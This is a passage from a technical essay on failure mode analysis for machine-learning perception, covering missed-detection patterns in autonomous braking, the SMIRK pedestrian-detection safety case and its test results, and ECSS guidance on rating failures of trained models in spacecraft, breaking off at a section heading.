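Czarnecki and Kuwajima compared their analysis with the University of Waterloo's own driving software, which uses a neural network to detect objects in lidar scans. They ran the software in a detailed simulator and removed the stopped vehicle from the detector's output for a number of frames in a row. A full approach lasted 56 frames. After they adjusted the model to match the simulated car, it predicted that 16 missed frames would be safe, 9 of which the tracker would bridge.

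The simulated car did better than the model predicted. In each set of 100 runs, it had no collisions with 23 missed frames, 17 with 24 and 100 with 27. The model was too cautious mainly because of its assumption that the car would accelerate as hard as possible whenever it lost track of the vehicle ahead. The real software accelerated more gently. The sharp rise in collisions between 23 and 27 missed frames supports the idea of a threshold.

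The check did not test whether the model was right about the timing or about scattered misses, because all the runs used a single unbroken gap at the moment that was worst according to the model. Zero collisions in 100 runs would also not be surprising if the true collision rate were 2 or 3 per cent.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima nevertheless base their safety argument on the simulated limit of 24 misses in 56 frames. The model's limit of 17 follows by proof from its assumptions, whereas the limit of 24 holds only if the simulations included the worst case. A cautious manufacturer might prefer the lower limit or run more tests close to the higher one.

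### Why a per-frame error rate is not enough

Developers often report a detector's performance as an error rate per frame. Suppose a detector misses a stopped lorry in 2 per cent of frames, or 3 of the 150 frames in an average approach. The table shows how often an approach would contain at least 19 misses under three assumptions.

| How the misses occur | Approaches with at least 19 misses |
|---|---|
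| Independently in each frame | About 1 in 4 billion |
| In unbroken runs of 30 frames, with at most one run per approach | 1 in 10 |
| In every frame for some lorries and never for the others | 1 in 50 |

The first figure comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the number of misses when each frame is like a separate toss of a weighted coin:

P(19 or more) = Σ C(150, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98¹⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 19 to 150

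Here C(150, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 150. The other two figures come from simple division. If one approach in ten contains a run of 30 missed frames, the average is 3 misses per approach, or 2 per cent of the 150 frames. A detector that never detects 1 lorry in 50 also misses 2 per cent of frames.

The per-frame miss rate alone gives very little information about the risk. With an average of 3 misses per approach, the share of approaches with 19 or more misses could be anywhere from zero to about 16 per cent (3/19). A team that knew nothing about how the misses were spread across approaches would have to reduce the miss rate to about one in 8 million frames to be sure that fewer than one approach in a million had 19 or more.

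Real misses are unlikely to be independent. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) points out that whether a detector finds an object depends mainly on the object and its surroundings, which hardly change from one frame to the next. A network that receives nearly the same input will usually make the same mistake. In one of the paper's recordings, a lidar detector loses a car for three frames in a row, probably because the car is far away and black, and black surfaces absorb laser light.

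The data in *MTBF Model for AVs* shows the same clustering. In 17 frames from 1.4 hours of recorded driving, a lidar detector missed an object in a way that could have caused a severe collision. Those frames belonged to only three events, which lasted about a second on average. Counting frames gives 12 errors an hour, while counting events gives 2. The calculation treats every frame as a new situation, so one miss lasting 500 frames counts the same as 100 misses lasting 5 frames each. *MTBF Model for AVs* acknowledges that these cases are very different in practice and leaves the duration of errors to future work.

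How long a miss lasts also matters for collisions. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) connected an open-source driving system to a simulator and made vehicles disappear from the system's list of detected objects. In some tests, the car followed another vehicle to a red light. They varied the share of time the vehicle was missing separately from the average length of the gaps, and ran each combination at least 30 times. The length of the gaps affected collisions much more than the share of time did.

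*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict this, but its result is weak evidence about real cars. The paper calculates the chance of an accident over about 9,100 hours of motorway driving. Increasing the average time for which the car overlooked a hazard from 0.8 to 3.2 seconds barely changed the result. But the model gives each overlooked hazard a fixed probability of ending in an accident, however long the car overlooks it, so the duration could hardly have mattered. In the braking example, the car can still stop safely if it overlooks the stopped vehicle for 0.8 seconds, but an S2 collision is possible at 3.2 seconds.

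Persistent errors can also mislead the tracker, although it is ordinary software. In an example from Motro and Ghosh, a tracker assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to a car's existence and assumes that the detector misses the car independently 5 per cent of the time. After three misses in a row, the probability falls to 11 per cent. If the tracker allows for misses that persist, it falls only to 87.5 per cent.

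False detections have the opposite effect. In another recording, the detector mistakes a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles for a single vehicle over several frames. A tracker that treats each frame as independent evidence calculates that the vehicle is almost certainly real. Motro and Ghosh changed their tracker to allow for persistent misses and persistent false detections, and tested it on ten recorded scenes with 281 vehicles. With their simpler lidar detector, the changed tracker scored 74.7 on a standard tracking measure, compared with 60.6 when it didn't allow for persistent false detections and 73.4 when it didn't allow for persistent misses.

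### What the method costs

Each scenario needs its own model. Czarnecki and Kuwajima have analysed six scenarios, including braking for a vehicle that merges in front and giving way at a junction. They have not yet analysed steering errors, so the method has no pattern for a lane detector that follows a tar seam. The limits also depend on the car's speed, brakes and driving policy. The figure of 19 in 150 applies only to the worked example, and 24 in 56 only to the Waterloo software.

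Over-approximation makes the analysis manageable but can exaggerate the danger. The two interruptions that caused an impact at 6 m/s lasted 4 seconds in total. According to the severity table, 4 seconds could lead to an S3 collision, but an impact at 6 m/s is only S1. A manufacturer could therefore reject a detector that would have been safe enough, or work for months to reduce misses that the tracker would have bridged.

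Testing also requires more data, because separate images can't show how long a miss lasts. Engineers need recordings of whole approaches, and each approach counts as only one piece of evidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a pattern occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches, they would need about 3,000 approaches in which it never occurs. Those recordings would contain 450,000 frames and cover only one group of conditions.

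The method also needs a correct answer to compare each output with. Perception has ground truth, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that prediction and planning do not. A prediction should cover the plausible futures in reasonable proportions. If the system gives a pedestrian a 30 per cent chance of crossing and the pedestrian stays on the pavement, the prediction was not necessarily wrong. Leaving out crossing altogether would be an error, but an analyst can't identify it only from what the pedestrian did next. Engineers can judge a planned action by how far it departs from a desired policy, such as the formula in the braking example. That works for stopping behind a lorry, but it is much harder for merging into heavy traffic, where several actions may be reasonable.

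### Writing the pattern into an FMEA row

An FMEA can describe a pattern of errors if the row includes a scenario and a count of errors over time. The table compares a conventional row with one based on the braking example. The causes and controls are illustrative.

| Column | Conventional entry | Entry with an error pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Detect stopped vehicles | Detect a stopped vehicle ahead throughout an approach from 15 m/s |
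| Failure mode | Stopped vehicle not detected | Vehicle missing from at least 19 of 150 frames |
| Effect | Car does not brake and hits the vehicle | Missed braking may add up to 1.97 seconds or more, so a collision is possible |
| Severity | S3 | At most S0 from 19 misses, S1 from 23, S2 from 28 and S3 from 36 |
| Cause | Fog, glare, unusual vehicle | Groups of conditions in which tests show the pattern most often |
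| Occurrence | Missed frames as a share of all frames | Approaches with the pattern per kilometre driven |
| Controls | More training images | More training images, a tracker that bridges short gaps, a second type of sensor, a lower speed in fog |

A second type of sensor may fail at the same time as the first, for example in fog or when the vehicle is unusual. Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest defining a pattern over both outputs, such as "camera and lidar miss the vehicle in the same frames", instead of multiplying the two sensors' error rates.

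The new row does not treat one missed frame as a potentially fatal failure, and it gives the detector's testers something to count. The severity levels overlap, since an approach with 36 misses also has at least 19. If the team gives each level its own row, it should count each approach only once, at the highest level it reaches.

The row for false detections needs its own error pattern. According to *MTBF Model for AVs*, a phantom object that makes a car brake hard for one second at 130 km/h causes a severe rear-end collision only if the vehicle behind is less than 20 metres away. The row should therefore state how long the phantom lasts and how closely the other vehicle follows. The team should read this row together with the one for missed detections, because a tracker that retains objects for longer will bridge more missed detections but will also retain phantom objects for longer.

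## Pedestrian detection: turning a failure mode into a testable requirement

The braking example assumed that testers can always tell whether a detector has missed a vehicle. For pedestrians, a team must first decide who counts as one, how far away the detector must find them and how closely its bounding box must fit. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published these decisions for an emergency braking system, along with its code, images and test results. Readers can therefore trace the worksheet entry "fails to detect a pedestrian" from the hazard to a measured rate.

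The system, SMIRK, brakes a simulated car for pedestrians. Borg and colleagues built it as a demonstrator and warn against using it in a real vehicle. It comes with a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The team followed AMLAS, a University of York method for making such arguments about machine learning. AMLAS calls for 34 pieces of evidence.

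### One pedestrian on an empty road

SMIRK works in four steps:

1. A radar detects an object ahead, and software calculates how soon the car would hit it.
2. If the answer is less than four seconds, a neural network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, a second network, part of a "safety cage", checks whether that part of the image resembles the training images. Fixed rules also reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
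4. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The second network compresses the image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds familiar kinds of image well, so a poor copy suggests that the object is unfamiliar.

The team identified SMIRK's two hazards in a workshop, not through an FMEA, but they match ordinary failure modes. A missed pedestrian is a loss, and "ghost braking", where the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, is a commission. The team gave the missed pedestrian the higher severity but rated it as easy to control, because the driver can still brake. That second rating seems generous, since SMIRK only matters when the driver has not braked. The team considered ghost braking almost impossible for the driver to counteract.

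The operational design domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

### Six requirements and their limits

Borg and colleagues turned the two hazards into requirements with numbers. The table pairs each one with the failure mode it limits.

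| Failure mode | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Misses a pedestrian | Identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93 per cent accuracy |
| Misses a nearby pedestrian | Miss at most 7 per cent within 50 metres |
| Reports a pedestrian who is not there | At most 1 false positive per 1,000 images within 80 metres |
| Keeps missing the same pedestrian | In 99 per cent of five-image sequences, miss the pedestrian no more than once |
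| Puts a pedestrian in the wrong place | Locate pedestrians within 50 centimetres |
| Reports too slowly | Process at least 10 images a second |

The 80-metre limit suits this car, which covers 78 metres in four seconds at top speed. The other figures are less specific to SMIRK. The 93 per cent comes from a worked example in AMLAS, and the limits on misses and false positives follow earlier research. The team adapted the two requirements on repeated misses and position from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), which studied a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

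A limit on missed detections can mean something different when it is reused in another system. The car in the crossing study takes 30 images a second, so five images last a sixth of a second, and the software that receives the detections ignores changes in a single image. SMIRK takes 10 images a second, so five images last half a second, in which the car can travel nearly 10 metres. A limit of one miss in five images therefore allows a gap three times as long in SMIRK as in the crossing study.

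Even the original figures need checking. Gauerhof and colleagues require detection at 50 metres so that a car at 60 km/h can stop comfortably within that distance. They assume that the car loses 20 km/h every second, so it stops in three seconds. With steady braking, it would travel 25 metres in that time, and it would cover 50 metres only if it didn't slow down. The 50-metre limit therefore does not follow from the assumed braking rate, though it is still usable and leaves room for gentler braking.

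### What counts as a pedestrian

No programmer could write a complete rule for recognising a person in an image. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, describes the paradox that machine learning is most useful where nobody can write an exact specification, which leaves engineers with nothing exact to test against. In their view, the training data take the place of the specification.

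For SMIRK, a pedestrian is in effect one of eight figures from the simulator's catalogue: six adults in casual or business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. The figure must be upright and no more than 80 metres away. SMIRK can therefore miss a person lying on the road without breaking any requirement. This would still be a failure under the definition of Avižienis and colleagues, because SMIRK's function is to avoid hitting people.

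The team also counted a predicted box as correct only if its intersection over union with the true box was at least 0.5. In one of their examples, the detector drew its box around most of a pedestrian, but the true box was much larger, probably because of a single pixel below the person's arm. The intersection over union was only 0.3, so the result counted as a false positive, even though a car would have been right to brake for that pedestrian.

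According to the written definitions, a badly fitting box is a false positive and not a miss, but the published counts suggest that such boxes were counted as both a commission (false positive) and a loss (miss). The pedestrian touches the edge of the picture in 1,031 verification images. In these images, the detector alone has 866 correct detections and 165 misses, which already add up to 1,031, but it also has 22 false positives.

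SMIRK's simulator provides exact labels. In images of real roads, people draw the bounding boxes, so Gauerhof and colleagues also set requirements for the labels. Each box must contain the whole pedestrian and be no more than 10 per cent larger than necessary in any dimension. If a labeller leaves an outstretched arm outside the box, a detector can seem to meet the 50-centimetre limit when it doesn't.

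They then compared their requirements with JAAD, a public set of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe. The cameras were suitable, but much else was missing for a car that should work in Britain by day in varied weather:

- Some British types of crossing do not appear at all.
- There is no fog, and nobody runs, carries an umbrella or wears a waterproof jacket.
- They found no people with disabilities and too little variety in skin colour and ethnicity.
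- Most pedestrians are much closer than 50 metres, the distance at which the car has to decide.

If the data are the specification, a detector trained on JAAD has no specification for a person with an umbrella in fog. An analyst could add that case to a worksheet, but a test on JAAD could not show how often the detector fails on it.

The crossing study also shows how much the result depends on the agreed limits. Gauerhof and colleagues trained a detector on JAAD and measured its log-average miss rate, which is the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over settings that produce few to many false positives. The table gives the rates by the pedestrian's height in the image and how much of the pedestrian is hidden.

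| Height in pixels | Not hidden | 25 to 75 per cent hidden | More than 75 per cent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 75 | 46.8% | 54.1% | 62.2% |
| 75 to 100 | 20.2% | 28.9% | 36.5% |
| 100 to 200 | 8.0% | 16.1% | 25.7% |
| 200 to 400 | 7.5% | 13.2% | 19.1% |
| 400 to 600 | 10.8% | 21.2% | 31.0% |

The overall rate for pedestrians taller than 50 pixels was 29 per cent. A team that raised the minimum height from 50 to 100 pixels would report a far better rate for the same detector. That minimum is legitimate only if it follows from what the car needs, which means calculating how many pixels tall a pedestrian 50 metres away appears in the car's camera.

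None of this showed that the detector met its requirements. The study sets no acceptable value for the miss rate. It had no way to test the limit of one miss in five images, and no images from scratched or worn cameras to test a requirement about component failures. Its videos came from only five locations, and most were filmed at one of them. The study presents exposing these gaps as a benefit of writing explicit requirements, which is fair because a single accuracy figure would have hidden them.

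### The test results

To produce SMIRK's images, Borg and colleagues put each of the eight figures through the same 616 scenarios, in which the figure crossed the road at various angles or walked along it. They added 100 scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, which SMIRK should ignore. They used three figures for training and two for the developers' own tests. Engineers who had not helped develop the detector ran the final verification on the remaining three: a woman in business clothes, the boy and the construction worker.

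| Measure | Limit used in the test | Detector alone | Detector with safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, within the limit of 50, and the slowest image took about 52 milliseconds, within the limit of 100. The engineers concluded that SMIRK, with its safety cage, met every requirement.

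The fourth row does not support that. The written requirement allows two or more misses in 1 per cent of sequences, but the test allowed 3 per cent, and the result was 2.3 per cent. Neither version meets the requirements as written. The detector alone has too many false positives, and the version with the cage misses a pedestrian more than once in too many sequences. Engineers face the same trade-off between false positives and misses when they choose a confidence threshold.

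For the first row, the team used an odd denominator, dividing the correct detections by all images, including about 5,900 without a pedestrian, where no correct detection is possible. The version with the cage was right in 98 per cent of the images that do show a pedestrian. The choice of denominator makes little difference here, but if half the test images showed no pedestrian, even a perfect detector would score 50 per cent and fail.

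The false positive rate applies to an even narrower set of objects. The team set the detector's confidence threshold to give 1 false positive per 1,000 images on data where cylinders were the only objects besides pedestrians. On the developers' test images, with spheres and cones, the rate was four times as high. The cage then rejected all the shapes, but the tests didn't include objects such as deer, road signs or wheelie bins. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated negative examples have very little variety and leave open how to specify better ones.

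The team also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios. They chose these from 2,430 possible combinations of the pedestrian's figure, position, speed and direction and the car's speed and distance, to cover every pair of values. SMIRK braked in all 25, as soon as the radar indicated a collision less than four seconds away. In 13 further scenarios, it never braked for a shape. The team repeated all 38 scenarios with small random changes and found no failures.

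Two of the 25 scenarios still ended in a collision. In one, the car was travelling at 11 m/s when a pedestrian appeared 15 metres away, and it hit them at 3.1 m/s. In the other, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the impact speed was 15.99 m/s, even though the detector met its requirement. Hard braking over even 10 metres would have removed several metres per second, so the radar probably triggered just before the impact. The team recorded the time and distance at which the radar triggered, but their results table gives only the delay between that signal and braking, which was zero.

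### Deriving a limit from an accepted risk

Nothing in SMIRK's safety case shows that missing 7 per cent of pedestrians is safe enough. To show that, engineers would have to connect the rate to crashes. The argument template of Salay and colleagues makes this connection by multiplying three quantities for each dangerous situation:

crash probability = exposure × misperception rate × crash rate

Exposure is how often the situation arises, the misperception rate is how often the detector then makes a dangerous run of errors, and the crash rate is how often such a run ends in a crash. Engineers add up the results for all situations, plus an allowance for situations nobody thought of. They also split the misperception rate by conditions that affect only perception, such as rain or crowding. FMEA is one way to show that the list of dangerous errors is complete.

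Salay and colleagues worked through one situation, a stopped car ahead in a town with a 40 km/h speed limit. They calculated that the lidar detector would have to miss the car in at least 14 of up to 55 frames to cause a crash. They then measured the detector's miss rates on public recordings and raised each one to allow for the sample size.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
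| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Bound on 14 or more misses in an approach | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |

The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes than in ordinary ones, but crowded scenes account for 89 per cent of the calculated risk. Their sample of only 67 frames leaves enough uncertainty to make the bound nearly 180 times higher than for ordinary scenes. If more testing brought it down to the same level, the total risk would fall by a factor of more than eight, with no change to the detector. Engineers who went by measured miss rates alone would have worked on ordinary scenes instead.

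The final bound on the probability of a crash is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, this allows one crash in about 126 hours, or 5,000 kilometres. Some of the assumptions are pessimistic, such as a stopped car at every junction. But the calculation also makes the optimistic assumption that misses are independent, although Salay and colleagues accept that an unusual car may be missed in every frame. If 1 car in 1,000 were missed in every frame, the risk in each approach would be about ten times the bound.

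Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, work in the opposite direction. They start from an accepted risk of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, based on the US accident rate, to work out how often a car on a motorway may overlook another vehicle. From recorded traffic, they estimate how often a one-second miss would lead to a collision at each distance. They then divide the accepted risk among the distances to keep the amount of test driving low.

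The limit for vehicles less than 25 metres away is 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour, or one in about 200,000 hours. Between 175 and 200 metres it is 1.6 × 10⁻³, or one in about 640 hours. Separate limits for each distance are more useful in a worksheet than a single rate, because developers can see where a miss matters most. Yu and colleagues note that their categories of perception error partly match the failure modes of an FMEA, so a team could take failure modes from a worksheet and use this method to set a limit for each.

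They treat position errors separately, by asking how bad the resulting crash could be. They allow a car doing 130 km/h behind one doing 80 to misjudge the distance by up to 17 metres, whereas SMIRK allows 50 centimetres. Their limit is so large because they accept a collision with a speed difference of up to 50 km/h. That might be defensible between two modern cars, but not for a pedestrian, so a team could not reuse the number even if it reused the method.

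The derivation leaves out phantom vehicles because it treats braking for them as low-risk, which contradicts SMIRK's hazard ratings. Its final check also fails. Yu and colleagues simulated a tracking system with improved detectors, found a miss rate of 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, and concluded that it met a limit of 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The measured number is larger than the limit even before conversion to an hourly rate. Their counts, 89 missed frames in about 5.8 million, give a lower rate, but at ten frames a second that is still one miss every two hours, while the limit allows one in 170,000 hours. The check also did not test the one-second misses to which the limit applies. It counted single missed frames, which may well be harmless.

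### The construction worker behind the average

Whatever limit a team sets, the measured rate is an average over the scenes it tested. SMIRK's verification results vary with who was in the picture.

| Pedestrian | Images | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Construction worker | 67,609 | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
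| Boy | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |
| Any of the three at the edge of the image | 1,031 | 165 (16%) | 226 (22%) |

Borg and colleagues consider the boy the most difficult case. Almost all missed detections of him occur beyond 80 metres, where he is only a few pixels tall. At closer range, detection performance is well within the limits.

They do not discuss the construction worker, whose results appear under the heading "male pedestrians" although he is the only man in the verification images. The detector found him almost every time, but the safety cage then rejected him, probably because none of the three figures used for training wore work clothes.

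All the misses caused by the cage occur within 50 metres. Each figure appears in about 29,000 images at that range, so with the cage, SMIRK missed the construction worker in roughly 9 per cent of them, above the 7 per cent limit. The average of 3.2 per cent passed because the test also included the woman and the boy. With nine people like the woman and one construction worker, the average would have been about 1 per cent, and the problem would have been even harder to notice.

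In a moving car, the consequences could be worse than the percentage implies. Once the cage has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps ignoring it whatever later images show, so one wrong rejection can become a permanent miss. SMIRK did brake for the worker in all eight system tests that included him (four scenarios, each repeated with small changes), but a failure that occurs one time in ten might easily not appear in eight tests.

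People at the edge of the image are another hidden group. Without the cage, SMIRK missed 165 images of them, and it also missed exactly 165 images within 50 metres. These are almost certainly the same images, so nearly every close-range miss was of someone entering or leaving the camera's view. That group includes anyone who steps out from the roadside just in front of the car.

The size of the data set gives little protection against this. Verification used 208,884 images, but they show only three people. The requirement that SMIRK detect pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance" was tested on only those three, and the result for one of them exceeded the limit.

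Combining several images doesn't solve the problem either. Kurzidem and colleagues tested a detector meant to stop a robot arm when a person comes near. On deliberately difficult images, it missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, or about 25 per cent. The limit was 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. They calculated that the chance of missing someone in nine images in a row is 0.25⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶. This is below the limit, but the calculation assumes the misses are independent.

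The paper's own examples show why misses in successive images would not be independent. A person bending down to tie a shoe, or hidden behind the box they are carrying, will look much the same nine images later. The comparison also mixes a figure per nine images with a figure per hour, and at ten images a second there are 4,000 groups of nine in an hour. Kurzidem and colleagues recognise the first problem and add a conventional motion detector, which would find the person with the box but perhaps not someone crouching very still. They also warn that a detector can have a high average precision and still make systematic errors.

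A worksheet row can avoid a misleading average by naming the groups and applying the limit to each. An entry for SMIRK might read as follows.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Detect an upright pedestrian within 50 metres, by day, on an empty country road |
| Failure mode | Misses more than 7 per cent of images for any listed group |
| Groups | Adults in ordinary clothes, children, people in work clothes, people at the edge of the image |
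| Effect | Car does not brake, or brakes too late |
| Cause | Safety cage rejects clothing that is absent from the training images |
| Controls | Work clothes in the training images for both networks, a rejection that expires after a few images, a wider camera view |

Each group needs its own test data, and the number of groups grows quickly when a team combines clothing with distance, light and direction of travel. The list also covers only differences that someone thought to label. SMIRK's engineers could have found the problem with the construction worker in their own results because they had recorded which figure was in each image. If the cage had rejected everyone carrying a red umbrella, and nobody had labelled umbrellas, those misses would have shown up only in the average.

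## Spacecraft: treating the model as a black box with failure probability one

SMIRK's engineers could count its errors on more than 200,000 images. A team building a lunar lander gets one landing and must rely largely on simulated data before then, so it has much weaker evidence of how often a trained model will fail.

The European Space Agency (ESA), national agencies and industry write common standards through the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) recommends at least an FMEA for a system with a trained model. Airbus led the working group, according to ESA's *Machine Learning Qualification Handbook*, a slide presentation on the project. The ECSS handbook is non-binding and supports the binding standards, but a chart from ECSS (2025) also lists a standard for machine learning software.

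ECSS's public review draft, *Machine learning qualification handbook* (2023), had a stricter rule that required analysts to assume the model fails with probability one unless someone could prove otherwise. ECSS removed this rule from the final edition, but that edition still uses severity to decide which failures need attention.

### Nothing below the model

In the draft, ECSS stated that engineers analyse software only by function, at every level of the system. The final edition omits that sentence but keeps the principle. A separate analysis covers how the software reacts to hardware failures. ECSS treats the trained model as a black box and as the lowest unit of software. It notes that a team can write the FMEA without knowing how the model's function will be implemented.

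Treating the model as a black box suits a neural network and lets the analysis start before anyone has trained the model. As with the sign reader, though, the worksheet has no lower level in which to look for causes. ECSS also assumes that the training phase raises no safety issues, so the worksheet has no row for a batch of wrongly labelled images, although other chapters of the handbook cover data quality.

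The ECSS example worksheet lists eight failure modes, three concerning the function and five concerning the unit's inputs and outputs. The table applies them, with illustrative examples, to a model that estimates a lander's height above the Moon.

| Failure mode | Example | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Function not performed | No height arrives | Software crash |
| Function performed wrongly | 620 metres reported as 670 | What the model learned |
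| Function performed at the wrong time | Height arrives half a second late | Overloaded processor |
| Too much data | Two images arrive instead of one | Interface |
| Too little data | Half an image arrives | Interface |
| Incorrect value | A faulty lidar sends a wrong range to the model, or the model sends 670 instead of 620 | Sensor, or what the model learned |
| Value out of range | Height of minus 40 metres | Sensor, or what the model learned |
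| Wrong data type | A 32-bit number where the receiver expects 16 bits | Programming mistake |

Conventional checks on amount, type, range and timing can catch most of these failure modes. The typical error of a learned model is a plausible but wrong number, which falls under "performed wrongly" or "incorrect value". These two entries overlap because the model's wrong output is both a function performed wrongly and an incorrect value. A team could remove the overlap by using "performed wrongly" for the model's own row and "incorrect value" for whatever receives its output.

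The final edition improves on the draft by giving a crash, a wrong answer and a late answer separate rows. The draft had only one entry for the function, "incorrect realization". But neither edition separates a height that is too great from one that is too small. ECSS's example function is "calculate pressure", and its cause and effect columns are blank, so the example stops before the direction of the error would matter.

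### Severity times probability

A FMECA adds a criticality rating to the FMEA. In the draft, ECSS calculated it as

criticality number = severity number × probability number

with each factor scored from 1 to 4. A failure was critical if the product was 6 or more, or if its consequences were catastrophic. The probability number was 1 up to 10⁻⁵, 2 up to 10⁻³, 3 up to 10⁻¹ and 4 above that.

For learned functions, ECSS then set the failure probability to 1, which scores 4, unless a team could prove a lower value mathematically "with high conviction". With a score of 4, only the last column of the matrix applies.

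| Severity | Typical consequence | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (4) | Loss of life | 4 | 8 | 12 | **16** |
| Critical (3) | Loss of mission | 3 | 6 | 9 | **12** |
| Major (2) | Major mission degradation | 2 | 4 | 6 | **8** |
| Negligible (1) | Minor degradation | 1 | 2 | 3 | **4** |

Every failure from "major" upwards is now critical. The criticality number is four times the severity, so it ranks failures just as severity alone would. ECSS also excludes software whose failure could be catastrophic and that has no independent protection, so most rows would score 12, 8 or 4.

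ECSS took the rule from IEC/TR 80002-1, a technical report on medical device software. According to the passage it quotes, every copy of a program contains the same defects, and nobody can predict which inputs each copy will receive. No agreed method exists for estimating how often such a defect causes a failure. The VDA also holds that software has no reliable failure probabilities, and ECSS adds that the problem is worse for machine learning.

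Another argument for the rule is that a team using measured error rates per image would do a lot of testing and arrive at the same critical list. The runway detector discussed below makes an error in about 20 per cent of test images, which would score 4 even without the rule. SMIRK's detector missed 0.18 per cent of nearby pedestrians, which scores 3. With a score of 3, a critical failure rates 9 and a major one 6, so both stay on the list.

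Removal from the list requires much stronger evidence. The probability of failure must be at most 10⁻³ if the failure is major and 10⁻⁵ if it is critical. As with the braking approaches, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 independent tests without a failure for the 10⁻³ limit and 300,000 for the 10⁻⁵ limit. Even that may not count as mathematical proof. In the final edition, ECSS describes formal methods that can prove limits on a network's output, but warns that they may be impractical for large models.

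The scale also gives no unit for probability, such as per estimate or per landing. A lander that estimates its height ten times a second during a ten-minute descent makes 6,000 estimates. If each has an independent 10⁻⁵ chance of being badly wrong, the chance of at least one bad estimate is about 6 per cent. The same model would score 1 if rated per estimate and 3 if rated per landing.

The main argument against the rule is that it gives developers no credit for improvement. Suppose one height model is badly wrong in 1 landing in 10 and another in 1 in 5,000. Unless someone can prove the second figure, both score 12, and the worksheet doesn't help a manager with money to fix only one of them decide which to choose. If nearly every row is critical, the label also no longer shows which rows need the most attention.

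The rule also merges the probability that the network fails on a given kind of image with the probability that such an image arrives. Setting the first to one is right for images the network gets wrong, but a team may know something about the second, for example from maps of the landing site. The worksheet could record an assumed failure for a named kind of input and, separately, an estimate of how often that input occurs.

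Some failures of a trained model do have a conventional failure rate. Radiation in space can flip a bit in the memory that stores a weight, which can change the model without retraining. In the standard 32-bit format, flipping one particular bit turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. ECSS suggests flipping bits on purpose to test the consequences. Engineers can use the radiation level and the memory chip to estimate how often bits flip, as they would for any other electronic part, so these failures should have their own row and probability.

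The final edition contains neither the criticality number nor the probability scale. Instead, ECSS advises teams to consider mitigation for any failure of "severity level 2 or higher". On the handbook's scale, level 1 is catastrophic and level 2 is critical, so the advice probably covers those two levels. But in the draft's version of that sentence, ECSS also recommended reducing failures to level 1, which makes sense only if level 1 is the mildest, and level 2 would then be "major". Two teams could therefore disagree about whether to consider mitigation for major mission degradation.

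### Firing the engine late or early

ECSS illustrates the process with a model that estimates the distance to the Moon's surface so that a lander knows when to fire its engines. If they fire too late, the lander crashes, which ECSS would probably rate as critical. If they fire too early, the lander uses more fuel and takes longer to descend, which matters less provided the lander has enough spare fuel and time to correct any other consequences.

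A simplified lander shows how unequal the two errors are. Suppose it is falling at 50 m/s at a height of 1,000 metres. Lunar gravity adds 1.62 m/s every second, and the engine, once lit, slows the lander by 3 m/s every second after overcoming gravity. To stop exactly at the surface, it must fire at the height h where

h = (50² + 2 × 1.62 × (1,000 − h)) / (2 × 3)

which gives 621 metres. The table shows what happens if the model is wrong by 50 metres and nothing corrects it afterwards.

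| Model's error | Engine fires at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reports 50 metres too much | 571 metres | Hits the surface at about 21 m/s |
| Reports 50 metres too little | 671 metres | Stops 77 metres above the surface |

After the early burn, the lander must descend another 77 metres under power. If it runs out of fuel there, it falls and hits the surface at about 16 m/s, so the early burn is mild only because of the fuel margin. The team should record that margin in the row, since someone may later reduce it to save weight.

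ECSS discusses the two errors separately, but its list of failure modes would put both under "performed wrongly". The worksheet needs separate rows for "height too great" and "height too small", as the lane centring analysis did for errors in opposite directions. Under the draft's scoring, the late burn would rate 12 and the early one 4 or 8, depending on the fuel.

ECSS suggests two kinds of cause, a failed distance sensor and inputs that were rare in the model's training data. The second is the learned error. Training on more such inputs can help, but a team can't list every unfamiliar input in advance, so ECSS puts most of its effort into limiting the damage.

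### The safety cage

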